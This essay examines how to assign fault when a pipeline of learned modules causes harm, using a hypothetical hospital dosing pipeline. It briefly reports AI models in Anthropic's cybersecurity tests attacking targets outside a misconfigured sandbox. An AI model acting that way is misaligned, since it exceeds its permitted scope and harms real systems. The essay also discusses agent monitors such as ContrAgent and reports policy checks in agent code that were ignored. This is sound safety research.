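An error of justification occurs when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. In one experiment, a classifier told wolves from dogs by the colour of the background, because the wolves in its training photographs often stood in snow. Similarly, the form reader might return 70 for an illegible weight because many patients in its training sample weighed about 70 kg. The dose would be right for a patient of that weight, so later modules would have nothing to detect. The error would do harm only when a lighter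 or heavier patient had an illegible form.

### One error with two names

The same error can belong to different categories for different modules. Buda and colleagues give the example of word embedding, in which a model turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar words get similar vectors. Engineers use these vectors as training data for another model. An incorrect vector is a prediction error for the embedding model and a design error for the system trained on it.

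Suppose the embedding model wrongly predicts very different vectors for "kg" and "kilograms", which mean the same thing. A downstream model that learns to recognise units from these vectors may then fail to apply what it learned about "kg" to forms that say "kilograms". The fault is in its training sample, even if its training engine worked perfectly. Correcting the vectors may not repair the downstream model, because it learned from the old ones and may need retraining.

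The upstream model's output can also be right by its own standard and still be bad training data. "Kg" and "lb" are both units of weight that follow a number, so an embedding model might reasonably give them similar vectors. A module that has to tell pounds from kilograms needs those vectors to be far apart. This is the same mismatch as in case 1, but it happens during training, so someone who inspects only the running pipeline won't see it.

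### Chains of miscomputation

Buda and colleagues extend this into a chain that runs from the real world to the training sample, the training engine, the learned model and the user. Each link only approximates the one before it, so the distance from a reference, such as the true distribution of cases, can grow from link to link. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients weigh more than 110 kg, but only 6% of those in the training sample do. The form reader, trained on few such weights, returns them for only 3% of patients. The gap from the true figure is four percentage points after sampling and seven after training. A later link can also narrow the gap, such as when engineers make the rare examples count more in training.

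Buda and colleagues tested Microsoft's Bing Image Creator with short prompts. Requests for a person holding a spoon or a fork gave realistic and varied pictures, but requests for a person holding a knife gave cartoonish male figures holding wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" to the knife prompt produced realistic pictures with knives. The researchers attribute this to an automatic step meant to prevent violent or biased images, though they examined only the outputs and could not observe that step. They call the result an *instruction miscomputation*, because it conflicts with what the user asked for, and also an *implementation miscomputation*, because the system carried out its designers' intentions badly.

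One test they describe for such errors checks whether the distribution of outputs stays close enough to the reference. This suits their main concern, bias against groups of people, but it can miss errors in individual cases. If the form reader in case 3 returned the previous patient's weight every time, its outputs over a year would be almost exactly the true list of weights, shifted by one patient. Their distribution would closely match that of the true weights, even though almost every dose would be wrong.

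### The verdicts on cases 1 and 2

| Position | Case 1: 154 lb treated as 154 kg | Case 2: 70 read as 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues | No module malfunctions, and the design is at fault | The form reader performs as expected of its type |
| De Haas and Houkes | Identical copies can do well or badly depending on the forms | A malfunction is possible even without a design error |
| Dewhurst | Every module computes correctly, and the design is at fault | The form reader correctly follows the rule it learned |
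| Buda and colleagues | No prediction error, but the dose conflicts with what the staff know | Prediction error, perhaps with a design error behind it |
| Deployment functions | The form reader malfunctions if its function is to supply kilograms | The form reader malfunctions |

None of the works discusses the dosing example, so these verdicts are inferences. "Design error" describes case 1 well as long as it refers to the design of the pipeline. Testing more copies of either module would not have revealed the mismatch.

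Case 2 is harder to classify for anyone who recognises only hardware failures and design errors. The hardware worked, and to call the misreading a design error, we would need to identify something the designers should have done differently. That may be possible if the training sample lacked forms like this one, but not if the marks were ambiguous and the designers had no other information to give the model. Buda and colleagues' category of prediction error fits better because it covers any wrong output, whether or not anyone made a mistake.

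## Checking each module against its specification

Someone repairing the hospital's pipeline can use the record of a failed run to compare what each module did with what its specification requires, without settling whether software can malfunction. In the 1980s, computer scientists formalized this comparison as model-based diagnosis and tested it on electronic circuits.

### Conflict sets and hitting sets

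Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, describes a system as a set of logical sentences about how its components behave and how they are connected. Each sentence about behaviour applies only if the component is normal, as in "if this adder is not abnormal, its output is the sum of its inputs". Reiter then adds the observations and the assumption that every component is normal. If the combined set of sentences is contradictory, at least one component must be abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose abnormality would remove the contradiction, meaning that no smaller set inside it would also remove it.

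A small circuit from de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, shows how to find such sets. Three multipliers feed two adders.

| Component | Calculation | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | 6 | – |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | 6 | – |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | 6 | – |
| A1 | M1 + M2 | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | M2 + M3 | 12 | 12 |

If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would give 12. It gives 10, so at least one of them is broken. These three form a conflict set, which is a set of components that cannot all be working. The circuit has another, less obvious conflict set. If M1 and A1 work, M2 must have supplied 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 should give 4 + 6 = 10, but it gives 12. So at least one of M1, M3, A1 and A2 is broken.

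A diagnosis has to include at least one member of every conflict set, which makes it a "hitting set". Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. This circuit has four: M1 alone, A1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with A2. M2 alone is not a diagnosis, because a wrong 4 from M2 would have made both sums wrong.

Choosing between the diagnoses requires more measurements. The method of de Kleer and Williams picks the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty, measured as the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each remaining diagnosis. Suppose each component breaks independently one time in 100. M1 and A1 then have a probability of about 49.5% each and the two pairs about 0.5% each, so the entropy is 1.08 bits. Measuring the output of M2 would nearly always give 6 and reduce the expected entropy only to 1.00 bits. Measuring the output of M1 would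 reduce it to 0.08 bits, because a 4 would show that M1 is broken and a 6 would leave A1 as by far the most likely fault.

These checks require only a description of each component's correct behaviour, not a list of the ways it can break. This is convenient for AI modules because they can be wrong in many ways.

### Diagnosing the dosing cases

The hospital's system description consists of the three modules' specifications. We will pretend for now that the form reader must return the right number every time.

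In case 3, the form says 70 kg and the pipeline releases 300 mg. A normal form reader and a normal calculator would have produced 140 mg, so these two modules form a conflict set. The checker is not part of it, since a normal checker releases 300 mg. The fault could therefore be in the form reader or the calculator, and a log of only the final dose would not be enough to tell which. The form reader passed 150 to the calculator, but a normal one would have passed 70, so the form reader is now the only diagnosis. The calculator could still be faulty, because one stuck at 300 mg would have given the same output.

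In case 1, the form contains 154, the form reader returns 154, the calculator outputs a dose of 308 mg and the checker releases it. The specifications predict all these observations, so there is no conflict set and the only diagnosis is the empty set. Reiter considers this the right answer, since we have no reason to suspect a component if we observe nothing wrong. But the patient has received more than twice the right dose, and no sentence in the description contradicts that dose.

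Adding the sentence "The released dose is 2 mg per kilogram of the patient's weight" wouldn't help the hospital locate the fault. If the sentence holds unconditionally, it contradicts the observations no matter which modules are abnormal, so no diagnosis exists. If it holds only when all three modules are normal, each module is a diagnosis on its own. No further measurement could distinguish the three, because each already does what its specification predicts.

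De Kleer and Williams distinguish troubleshooting (assuming that the model of a device is correct and looking for broken parts) from theory formation (assuming that the device is correct and changing the model). This method is a form of troubleshooting, but Case 1 is closer to theory formation because the hospital's description of its own pipeline was wrong. If the diagnosis is empty after a real overdose, the hospital learns only that the fault lies in the design.

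The hospital would learn more if it had listed the design's assumptions. The method's components need not be physical parts. The absence of short circuits can be one, for example, so the hospital could include "the forms give weights in kilograms" as a component. Once someone observed that the patient weighs 70 kg, the 154 on the form would contradict that assumption, and the method would return the assumption as the diagnosis. This works only for assumptions that someone thought to write down.

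*A Framework for Integrating Requirements-Based Design and Diagnosis*, by Provan, includes such assumptions in the description of every component. It calls a failure within a component's design conditions a hard fault and one outside them a soft fault. The distinction is meant for problems like one in aircraft maintenance, where a module sends out corrupted data and every module downstream reports a fault although its own hardware is fine. Provan gives the example of an autopilot unit that compares two signals. Of seven possible states, a model in use on a real aircraft reports a fault in six, while the version with assumptions reports a hard fault in only two.

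The hospital's calculator would have a soft fault in all three cases, because it never received the patient's weight in kilograms. Provan treats frequent soft faults as a sign that people are using a device in ways its designers did not plan for. That would be a useful warning in case 1 if something in the pipeline could detect the broken assumption.

### Blame at an interface

Programmers can use contracts to assign blame as well as to describe behaviour. Under Meyer's rule, the caller is at fault if a precondition is broken, and the routine it called is at fault if a postcondition is broken. According to *Does blame shifting work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020), the practical purpose of blame is to narrow down the code that a programmer has to examine.

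Blame is harder to assign when one program gives another a tool instead of a number. Suppose the hospital replaces the calculator with a language-model agent and gives it a lookup tool, which accepts a drug's generic name and returns a dose per kilogram. Nobody can verify in advance that the agent and the tool will always behave correctly, so they have to be checked when the agent uses the tool. If the agent sends a brand name, the agent is at fault. If it sends a generic name and gets back a negative dose, the tool's supplier is at fault. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the general rule that whoever supplied the bad value is to blame, whichever way the value travelled. BLADE, a method for finding faults in agent logs, borrows this idea.

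Case 1 becomes easy to locate once a contract mentions the unit. The hospital could write such a contract in several ways.

| New rule | What happens to the form with 154 lb | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The form reader must return a unit | It returns "154" | Form reader |
| The form reader must convert to kilograms | It returns "154 lb" | Form reader |
| The calculator must convert to kilograms | It receives "154 lb" and prescribes 308 mg | Calculator |
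| The connecting code must convert to kilograms | It receives "154 lb" and passes on "154" | Connecting code |
| Clinics must record kilograms | A nurse writes "154 lb" | Clinic |

The patient is at risk of the same overdose in every row, but which module is at fault depends on the rule the designers choose. Their choice is limited because only the form reader has access to the unit on the paper, so a later module can convert pounds to kilograms only if the form reader passes the unit on. If it does, any module can do the conversion, as long as it happens exactly once. A rule written after an overdose can't settle which module was at fault for it.

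A program can check for a missing unit without knowing anything about the patient. Most of what the hospital wants from the form reader is harder to check. Findler and Felleisen note that contracts usually cover only some aspects of a function's behaviour. Their simplest contract for a square-root function requires only that the result not be negative, so a function that returned 5 as the square root of 9 would satisfy it. Their stricter version requires the square of the result to be within 0.01 of the input. The form reader has no equally simple test. To verify that it returned the number on the form, a program would have to read the form, which is the form reader's job. "170 kg" in case 2 and "150 kg" in case 3 would both pass a check for a number with a unit.

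### Contracts around language models

Programs that call language models have the same weakness. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on its reply. The code alone does not show which checks are missing, so the researchers needed an independent standard. One AI agent worked out the contract each call needed from a description of the call's purpose, without seeing the code, while another listed the checks the code performed. Human reviewers examined the results.

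For 82% of the calls, the program ran checks both before and after, but only 5.3% met their whole contract. The checks mostly tested format, meaning whether the program could parse a reply, and less often whether the content was acceptable.

In some systems, the fault was in the receiver. STORM, which writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy check refused a click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. In JARVIS, by contrast, the model supplied the bad value. In all five test runs it picked a tool that wasn't among the candidates, and the program did not detect the error.

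Of the constraints in the expected contracts, 63% were unmet, but for only 7% of these gaps would the missing check have blocked or narrowed a route to a security problem. Weng and colleagues traced this 7% to 60 underlying flaws and triggered 38 of them. Small code changes stopped the original exploit every time but closed the hole completely in only 23 cases. The researchers also acknowledge that other analysts might have written slightly different contracts, so the percentages partly reflect choices like those in the table above.

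### Testing a permitted error rate

The form reader's real specification allows errors on 1% of forms, so a single wrong number is consistent with it. Model-based diagnosis therefore returns the empty set for case 2, as it does for case 1.

One error is still weak evidence. Suppose the hospital suspects that the true error rate is 2%. A misreading is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it doubles the odds that the suspicion is right. But each correct reading lowers those odds by about 1%, so 68 correct readings cancel the effect of one misreading.

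To do better, the hospital has to count errors over many forms. If it checks n forms and each has the same probability p of an error, independently of the rest, the probability of at least c errors is

P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from c to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k forms out of n. In 1,000 forms we would expect 10 errors at a rate of 1% and 20 at 2%, but chance can move both numbers. The table uses the lowest threshold that would reject an acceptable form reader no more than about 5% of the time.

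| Forms checked | Reject the form reader at | Chance of rejecting it if its rate is 1% | Chance of rejecting it if its rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 errors | 2% | 14% |
| 500 | 10 errors | 3% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 16 errors | 5% | 85% |
| 1,570 | 23 errors | 5% | 95% |

So the hospital needs between 1,000 and 1,600 forms, and somebody has to find the correct weight for each. The test's precision depends on the number of errors rather than the number of forms, so stricter specifications take far longer to test. Telling an error rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000 takes about 100 times as many forms.

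The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If one clinic's new form caused all 16 errors, they would be much weaker evidence about the form reader in general. The specification should state which forms the 99% refers to. Suppose the form reader is right on 99.5% of printed forms but only 90% of handwritten ones. If 5% of the hospital's forms are handwritten, its overall accuracy is just over 99% and it meets its specification, but a clinic that fills in every form by hand would get a wrong weight from one form in ten.

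Even a conclusive count would not explain one patient's overdose. If the form reader errs on 2% of forms and its specification allows 1%, half of its errors are within the allowance, but nothing identifies the 170 as part of either half. The hospital can use the count to decide whether to replace the form reader, but determining whether the 170 caused this overdose requires a counterfactual test of that single run.

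### Models that have no specification

Each form at least has a right answer, but for some learned modules, people can't even agree on what the right output would be. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* shows how this complicates assigning blame, using a captioning system in which one model detects objects in a photograph, another writes 500 sentences about them, and a third picks the best sentence.

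The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", but the photograph showed no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence. The language model then used the word in an odd sentence, which it ranked only 108th. The last model chose that sentence, though none of its other top candidates was much good. All three models did badly, but none broke a rule, because no rule sets a minimum confidence or a limit on how odd a sentence may be. Reiter's method can't start here because it needs a description that predicts what each component does when it works normally.

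Engineers judge such models by whether they are good enough for a purpose. An accuracy of 30% may be excellent for one problem, while 99% is merely acceptable for another. Accuracy figures don't combine the way specifications do. If every component of a tax program is correct for any valid input, so is the whole program, at least in principle. But the accuracy of three models on their own test data does not determine the accuracy of the pipeline's captions, because two of the models receive input that contains another model's mistakes.

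*Feature Interactions on Steroids* also argues that ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. One plugin for the blogging software WordPress replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. Each plugin works on its own, and it is hard to see how a better specification for either would help. Nobody could use them together if both could assume an untouched post, and a plugin that had to accept any change other plugins made could guarantee almost nothing.

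Engineers handle this by testing the modules together and deciding in advance how to resolve disagreements between them. A self-driving car, for example, can always follow the lowest speed that any module suggests. The hospital couldn't always choose the lowest dose, because too low a dose can also harm a patient, but it could send any disagreement between two readings to a nurse.

### Recent contracts for models and agents

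Researchers have recently proposed several ways to write contracts for modules that have no exact specification. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), a contract lists what each agent must receive and produce, such as a review log from the agent that reviews code. With only this list, a developer can detect that a review is missing but can't tell whether a completed review was careless.

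*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. This would suit the form reader. If the contract accepted "unclear, ask the nurse" for a form with a stray pen stroke, the supplier could meet it without guessing, and the hospital could reasonably demand far fewer than 1% confident errors. The hospital would also have to limit how often the form reader may decline, because otherwise one that always asked the nurse would pass.

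Other contracts contain probabilities. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026), a component satisfies its contract if it succeeds at each task with at least the promised probability. Proving a breach involves the same counting problem that the hospital faces. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) deals with the combined reliability of several such agents, without assuming that they fail independently. In the simplest bound of this kind, if three modules each break their contract at most 1% of the time, then all three keep their contracts at least 97% of the time, however their failures are correlated. Such a bound does not cover gaps between contracts, like the one in case 1.

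*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which compares an agent's tool calls with contracts and reports failed assumptions separately from guarantees the agent broke. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the agent guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. If the data are invalid, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the agent's environment.

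That verdict is right for a module like the calculator, which cannot detect that its input might be wrong, but it may be too lenient for a module that can. If the contract for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had assumed that there was no internet access, the misconfiguration would have broken that assumption and cleared models that Anthropic later judged reckless. A stricter contract would replace the assumption with a guarantee that the model stops when its surroundings look real. That guarantee would be hard to enforce with ContrAgent, because its checks are fixed tests, such as whether a field matches a pattern or how often the agent has called a tool. However, ContrAgent can check calls before they run, in which case it blocks an action if either an assumption or a guarantee has failed. Checking that the target's address was on an approved list could therefore have stopped the attacks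 without anyone deciding who was to blame.

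## Asking what would have happened if a module had behaved differently

A module can break its contract without contributing to the harm. In the film *Flight*, a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying an airliner, and the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff had not replaced a part when it was due. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, use the story to distinguish deviation from causation. The pilot and the staff both deviated from procedure, but only the staff's deviation caused the dive. Checking everyone against the rules would turn up both deviations. To find out which one caused the dive, investigators have to ask what would have happened if the pilot, or the staff, had behaved correctly.

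### Correcting a module in the recorded run

Gössler and Le Métayer (2015) turned that question into a procedure in *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*. It needs a contract for each component, a safety property that the whole system should have, and the record of one run in which the system violated that property. The investigators then do the following:

1. They list the components whose recorded behaviour broke their contracts.
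2. They pick one or more of these as suspects and work out which parts of the record the suspects' faults could have affected. These parts form the "cone of influence".
3. They keep everything outside the cone and replace what is inside it with behaviour that the contracts allow.
4. If the violation disappears in every version of the run that they can build this way, the suspects' faults caused it.

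In case 3, the form reader is the only suspect, because it returned the previous patient's weight. If it had returned 70, a calculator that met its contract would have prescribed 140 mg and the checker would have released that dose. The overdose would not have happened, so the form reader's fault caused it.

This assumes that a correct form reader returns the right number, but its contract allows errors on 1% of forms. A form reader that met its contract could still have returned 170, and the patient would have received 340 mg. If we took the contract literally, the form reader would not be at fault, because the violation has to disappear in every version of the run in which it meets its contract. For modules with a permitted error rate, it makes more sense to ask whether the correction would have made the harm much less likely.

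The procedure tests for a necessary cause, a fault without which the harm would not have happened. A sufficient cause is a fault that would have led to the harm even if every other module had behaved correctly. The form reader's fault in case 3 is both, since the other two modules behaved correctly.

*Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, by Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, gives an example in which the two tests disagree. Three devices share a battery and may together use at most 31 units of energy per step. The first device uses 6 units, as allowed. The second uses 20, although its allowance is 12. The third uses 7 when it should have used only 1, because its contract requires it to cut back when another device takes too much. The total is 33. It would have been 25 if the second device had kept to its allowance and 27 if the third had cut back, so each fault was necessary.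 Neither was sufficient, because the limit would have held if only one device had misbehaved.

Fixing either device can prevent a repeat, but making a supplier pay requires more care. Dimitrova and colleagues recommend stricter definitions of cause for liability than for debugging.

### Carrying the correction through the other modules

Investigators can't simply change one entry in the record and leave the rest alone. If they changed the 150 in case 3 to 70, the record would show a calculator that received 70 and still prescribed 300 mg. Because the overdose would remain, the fault would seem to be in the calculator rather than the form reader.

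*Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) illustrates the same problem with three programs that take turns using a shared resource. The second program may not start before time 3, but it starts at time 2, while the first is still using the resource. The third starts at time 6 instead of 7, which breaks its contract but does not affect the other programs. If investigators correct only the second program's record, that record will show a start at time 3, but the resource's record will still show a start at time 2. No real run could have produced both records, so investigators can't conclude anything from them. They also have to correct everything that depended on the early start.

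If a module worked, its contract indicates what it would have done with the corrected input, but a broken module's behavior is harder to predict. *A Hybrid Approach to Causality Analysis* (Wang, Geoffroy and colleagues, 2015) shows why, using the example of a pump that gives painkillers when a patient presses a button. An oximeter measures the oxygen in the patient's blood, and a controller uses the reading to limit how long the pump may run. The patient's oxygen level must not drop below 70%.

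In a simulated run with planted faults, the true level is 71% but the oximeter reads 75%. For that reading, the controller should allow one unit of infusion, but it allows three. The pump runs for two units, the most it gives per request, and the level drops to 69%.

Whether a correct oximeter would have kept the patient safe depends on how the controller would have responded to the correct reading. An earlier version of the method assumed that a broken component would repeat its recorded output unless it was one of the suspects being corrected. Under that assumption, the controller would again have allowed three units, so the oximeter's fault made no difference. But the record does not show how this controller responds to a reading of 71%. Wang and colleagues therefore run the controller on its own with the corrected reading and observe what it does. They call this a hybrid approach because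 it combines the recorded run with new runs of individual components.

| Units the controller allows at 71% | Patient stays safe | Oximeter's fault was a necessary cause | Oximeter's fault induced the controller's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 or more | No | No | No |

In the first row, the controller breaks its contract only because the oximeter gave it a wrong reading. When Wang and colleagues find this, they blame the oximeter instead of blaming the two components jointly. They still list the controller's fault as a separate cause in every row, since the patient would have been safe if the controller had allowed one unit at 75%, as it should have. That seems right, because the controller responded incorrectly to the wrong number it received, unlike the calculator in case 3.

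Rerunning a component works only if it gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs, even when it is faulty. A language model often doesn't, so one rerun shows only one of its possible outputs. If a component has memory, investigators must also give it the inputs it received earlier. For example, a fresh copy of the form reader in case 3 would have no old weight stored, so it would not return 150 unless investigators gave it the earlier forms before this patient's form. The number of tests can also grow quickly, because n broken components form 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of suspects. Wang and colleagues expect n to be small in practice.

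Researchers have begun to adapt these ideas to language-model agents. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning the later steps changes the outcome. *BLADE* (2026) examines the handoffs between steps to distinguish an agent that misread a correct source from one that accurately passed on an earlier mistake.

### Causal models and the degree of responsibility

A structural causal model describes a system without mentioning contracts. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables. For the dosing pipeline, the equations could be:

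- reading = the number that the form reader extracts from the form
- dose = 2 × reading
- released = yes if dose ≤ 400, otherwise no

To ask a counterfactual question, an investigator replaces one equation with a fixed value and recalculates the rest. In case 3, correcting the reading to 70 changes the dose to 140 mg.

The simplest definition of a cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. It breaks down when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no voter could have changed the result alone, so no vote would count as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition therefore lets the investigator change other things first. An event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after those changes, provided that the changes would not have altered the outcome on their own. (The full definition has further conditions.)

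Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use this to define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the winner, so each vote has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 for each vote on the winning side, so each of those votes has degree 1.

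Now suppose the hospital adds a second form reader and prescribes from the higher of the two readings. A form gives the weight as 70 kg, and both form readers return 170. Correcting only one would not have helped, since the other would still have led to a dose of 340 mg. The outcome depends on each form reader only after the other is corrected, so k is 1 and each has degree 1/2.

If the pipeline released a dose only when both readings agreed, correcting either form reader would have stopped the overdose, and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1. This safer design gives them a higher degree for the same two mistakes. A low degree therefore means that something else would have caused the harm anyway, not that the module's mistake was small.

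Chockler and Halpern also propose using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, since a component with degree 1 is critical to an outcome. To measure fault tolerance, the hospital should look at days when nothing goes wrong.

| How the pipeline uses two readings | Each form reader's degree for a safe result, if both are right | Each form reader's degree for an overdose, if both return 170 |
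|---|---|---|
| Prescribes from the higher one | 1 | 1/2 |
| Releases a dose only if they agree | 1/2 | 1 |

With the first design, one misreading is enough to hurt a patient. With the second, it takes two matching ones.

These numbers depend on how the model is written. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, both throws count as causes. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's does. The difference is reasonable because the second model includes a relevant fact that the first leaves out.

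*Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani, 2017) describes a more troubling example, in which two models of the same facts give different causes. Three switches can each be set to −1, 0 or 1. One lamp is on if at least two switches have the same setting, and another is on if at least one of the three settings is unused. These conditions are equivalent, so the lamps always go on and off together. Suppose switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are at −1. Under a later version of Halpern's definition, B and C are causes of both lamps being on, but A is a cause only of the second lamp being on. This difference arises because the second lamp's equations include extra variables that represent which settings are unused, and the definition allows an investigator to hold one of those variables fixed while changing A.

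Two engineers who both describe a pipeline correctly could therefore identify different causes. Gössler and colleagues blame the way researchers develop definitions of causation, which is to test them against intuitions about a few simple stories and revise them when a new story doesn't fit. They would prefer to start with requirements that any definition should meet, such as identifying the same causes in equivalent models.

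### Too few suspects or too many

In case 1, where the form gave the weight in pounds, no module broke its contract, so an investigator who follows Gössler and Le Métayer's procedure has no module to list in the first step. In presenting similar methods, Wang and colleagues, Gössler and Aştefănoaei, and Dimitrova and colleagues all explicitly assume that the system can violate its safety property only if some component has violated its contract, and case 1 is a counterexample to that assumption.

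Model-based diagnosis has the same gap, and *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) helps explain why. It proves that a component is a counterfactual cause exactly when it is a diagnosis on its own. More generally, a component's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest diagnosis that contains it. In the circuit of three multipliers and two adders, M1 and A1 each have degree 1, and the other three components each have degree 1/2. In case 1, the only diagnosis is the empty set, so every module has degree 0.

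A structural causal model has no such restriction, because its variables can include things that nobody was required to do. Suppose the existing calculator stops with an error if it receives anything except a bare number. Then adding a unit to the form reader's output, making the calculator check for a unit, and lowering the checker's limit to 300 mg would each have prevented the overdose. For the omission of each change, k is 0, so the degree is 1. All three degrees can be 1 because they are not shares of a total.

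The measure thus gives the hospital no reason to prefer one change to another. It also doesn't reflect that either of the first two would stop the pipeline for every patient, including those whose forms are in kilograms. The existing calculator would reject "70 kg" just as it rejects "154 lb", and a calculator that required a unit would reject every number from the existing form reader. The hospital would have to change both modules to get the right dose from this form.

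Some of this information comes back if the investigator asks about a different outcome, namely that the patient did not get the right dose.

| What was missing in case 1 | Degree for the overdose | Degree for the lack of a right dose |
|---|---|---|
| A unit in the form reader's output | 1 | 1/2 |
| A calculator that requires a unit and converts pounds | 1 | 1/2 |
| A limit of 300 mg in the checker | 1 | 0 |
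| A form that accepts kilograms only | 1 | 1 |

By this measure the form looks like the best place for a repair, but a nurse who converted every weight before writing it down would also have degree 1 in both columns, and so would anything else that got "70" onto the paper. An investigator can keep adding such possibilities as long as the model can include them.

So methods that start from broken contracts find no candidate causes when every module kept its contract, while methods that allow any change find too many. Whoever connected the modules may not be to blame either, because they may have had no way of knowing about the mismatch. *04511 Breakout Group* (Bredereke, Larsson and colleagues, 2006) describes a working group which noted that sometimes no smaller group of components is to blame for a failure of the whole, and that the integrator isn't necessarily at fault either. The group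 added that blaming the wrong component may sometimes be better than blaming none, because it starts an investigation.

### Norms, cost and foreseeability

People often pick one cause out of many. Halpern's *Actual Causality* gives the example of a driver who admits that it was raining and that he was drunk, but insists that faulty brakes caused the accident and is suing the manufacturer. All three may have been necessary for the accident, but the driver chooses the one that somebody else had a duty to prevent.

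Duties are one way to narrow the list of causes. Datta and colleagues' definition of a cause can include people who did nothing wrong. In their example, a user checks a server's identity with three independent services, all three lie, and the user sends a password to an impostor. The user followed the rules, but the theft could not have happened without the user's message, so that message is part of the cause. Datta and colleagues leave excusing blameless participants to a later step.

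*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that investigators separate a component that merely passed on a bad value from one that had both the information and the responsibility to reject it. It also suggests taking those responsibilities from the contracts in force during the run, since investigators will otherwise invent them in hindsight.

In case 1, the form reader had the information, because "lb" was on the paper, but its contract required it to leave out the unit. The calculator had neither the information nor the duty. The test therefore correctly clears both modules, but it doesn't settle whether someone outside the pipeline had a duty. NCC MERP recommends that forms prompt for weight only in metric units, which plausibly gave whoever designed the form such a duty.

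Drawbacks can also rule out some candidates. A 300 mg limit would catch pounds read as kilograms only in patients who weigh more than 150 lb, and it would block the correct dose for anyone over 150 kg. Recording units and converting them works at any weight and takes a few lines of code. It would be odd to blame the hospital for not having the limit when a more effective safeguard with fewer drawbacks was available.

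Foreseeability depends on what someone knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility over all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by probability. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, they all have degree of blame 1/10.

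In case 1, suppose that the programmer who connected the modules did not handle units. If the hospital uses forms in pounds, this omission has degree of responsibility 1 for the resulting overdose, and otherwise there is no such overdose. The programmer's degree of blame is therefore the probability the programmer assigned to the hospital using pounds, which is 0 if the programmer never thought of pounds.

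That seems too lenient, and Chockler and Halpern allow using what the person should have believed instead. Their example is a doctor who didn't know about a drug's well-documented side effects. In the survey that the Emergency Nurses Association cites, fewer than 60% of hospitals used kilograms only, so a programmer working for a US hospital who had looked it up should have put the probability above 40%. The formula can't determine whether the programmer had a duty to look it up.

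### Dividing liability into shares

In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi (2026) try to turn actual causes into shares of liability that suppliers could write into their contracts. They look for the smallest sets of components that would have prevented a failure if they had met their specifications. A component's share depends on how much difference correcting it makes once the rest of its set is correct.

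In one example, an automatic braking system fails if the braking force reaches 250 units. A speedometer, a radar and a control unit all exceed their permitted tolerances, and the force is 326.

| Components brought back within tolerance | Braking force |
|---|---|
| None | 326 |
| Speedometer | 262 |
| Radar | 297.5 |
| Control unit | 317 |
| Speedometer and radar | 239.5 |

Only the pair in the last row prevents the failure without any unnecessary repair. Correcting the speedometer after the radar removes the remaining excess of 47.5 units, while correcting the radar after the speedometer removes the remaining 12. The speedometer's supplier therefore bears about 80% of the liability and the radar's about 20%. The control unit's supplier pays nothing, even though its product was faulty, because no smallest solution includes correcting it. If the model allows only these corrections, Chockler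 and Halpern's measure gives the speedometer and the radar 1/2 each, because it counts changes regardless of their size.

Aryan and colleagues prove that a component that meets its specification is never part of a cause and so never bears liability. Suppliers will like that guarantee, but it means that nobody in the pipeline is liable in case 1. Aryan and colleagues leave design flaws to future work. In case 2, the form reader would bear all the liability for returning 170, even though its real contract tolerates a 1% error rate, because their specifications give a correct value or range for every input and don't allow for occasional errors.

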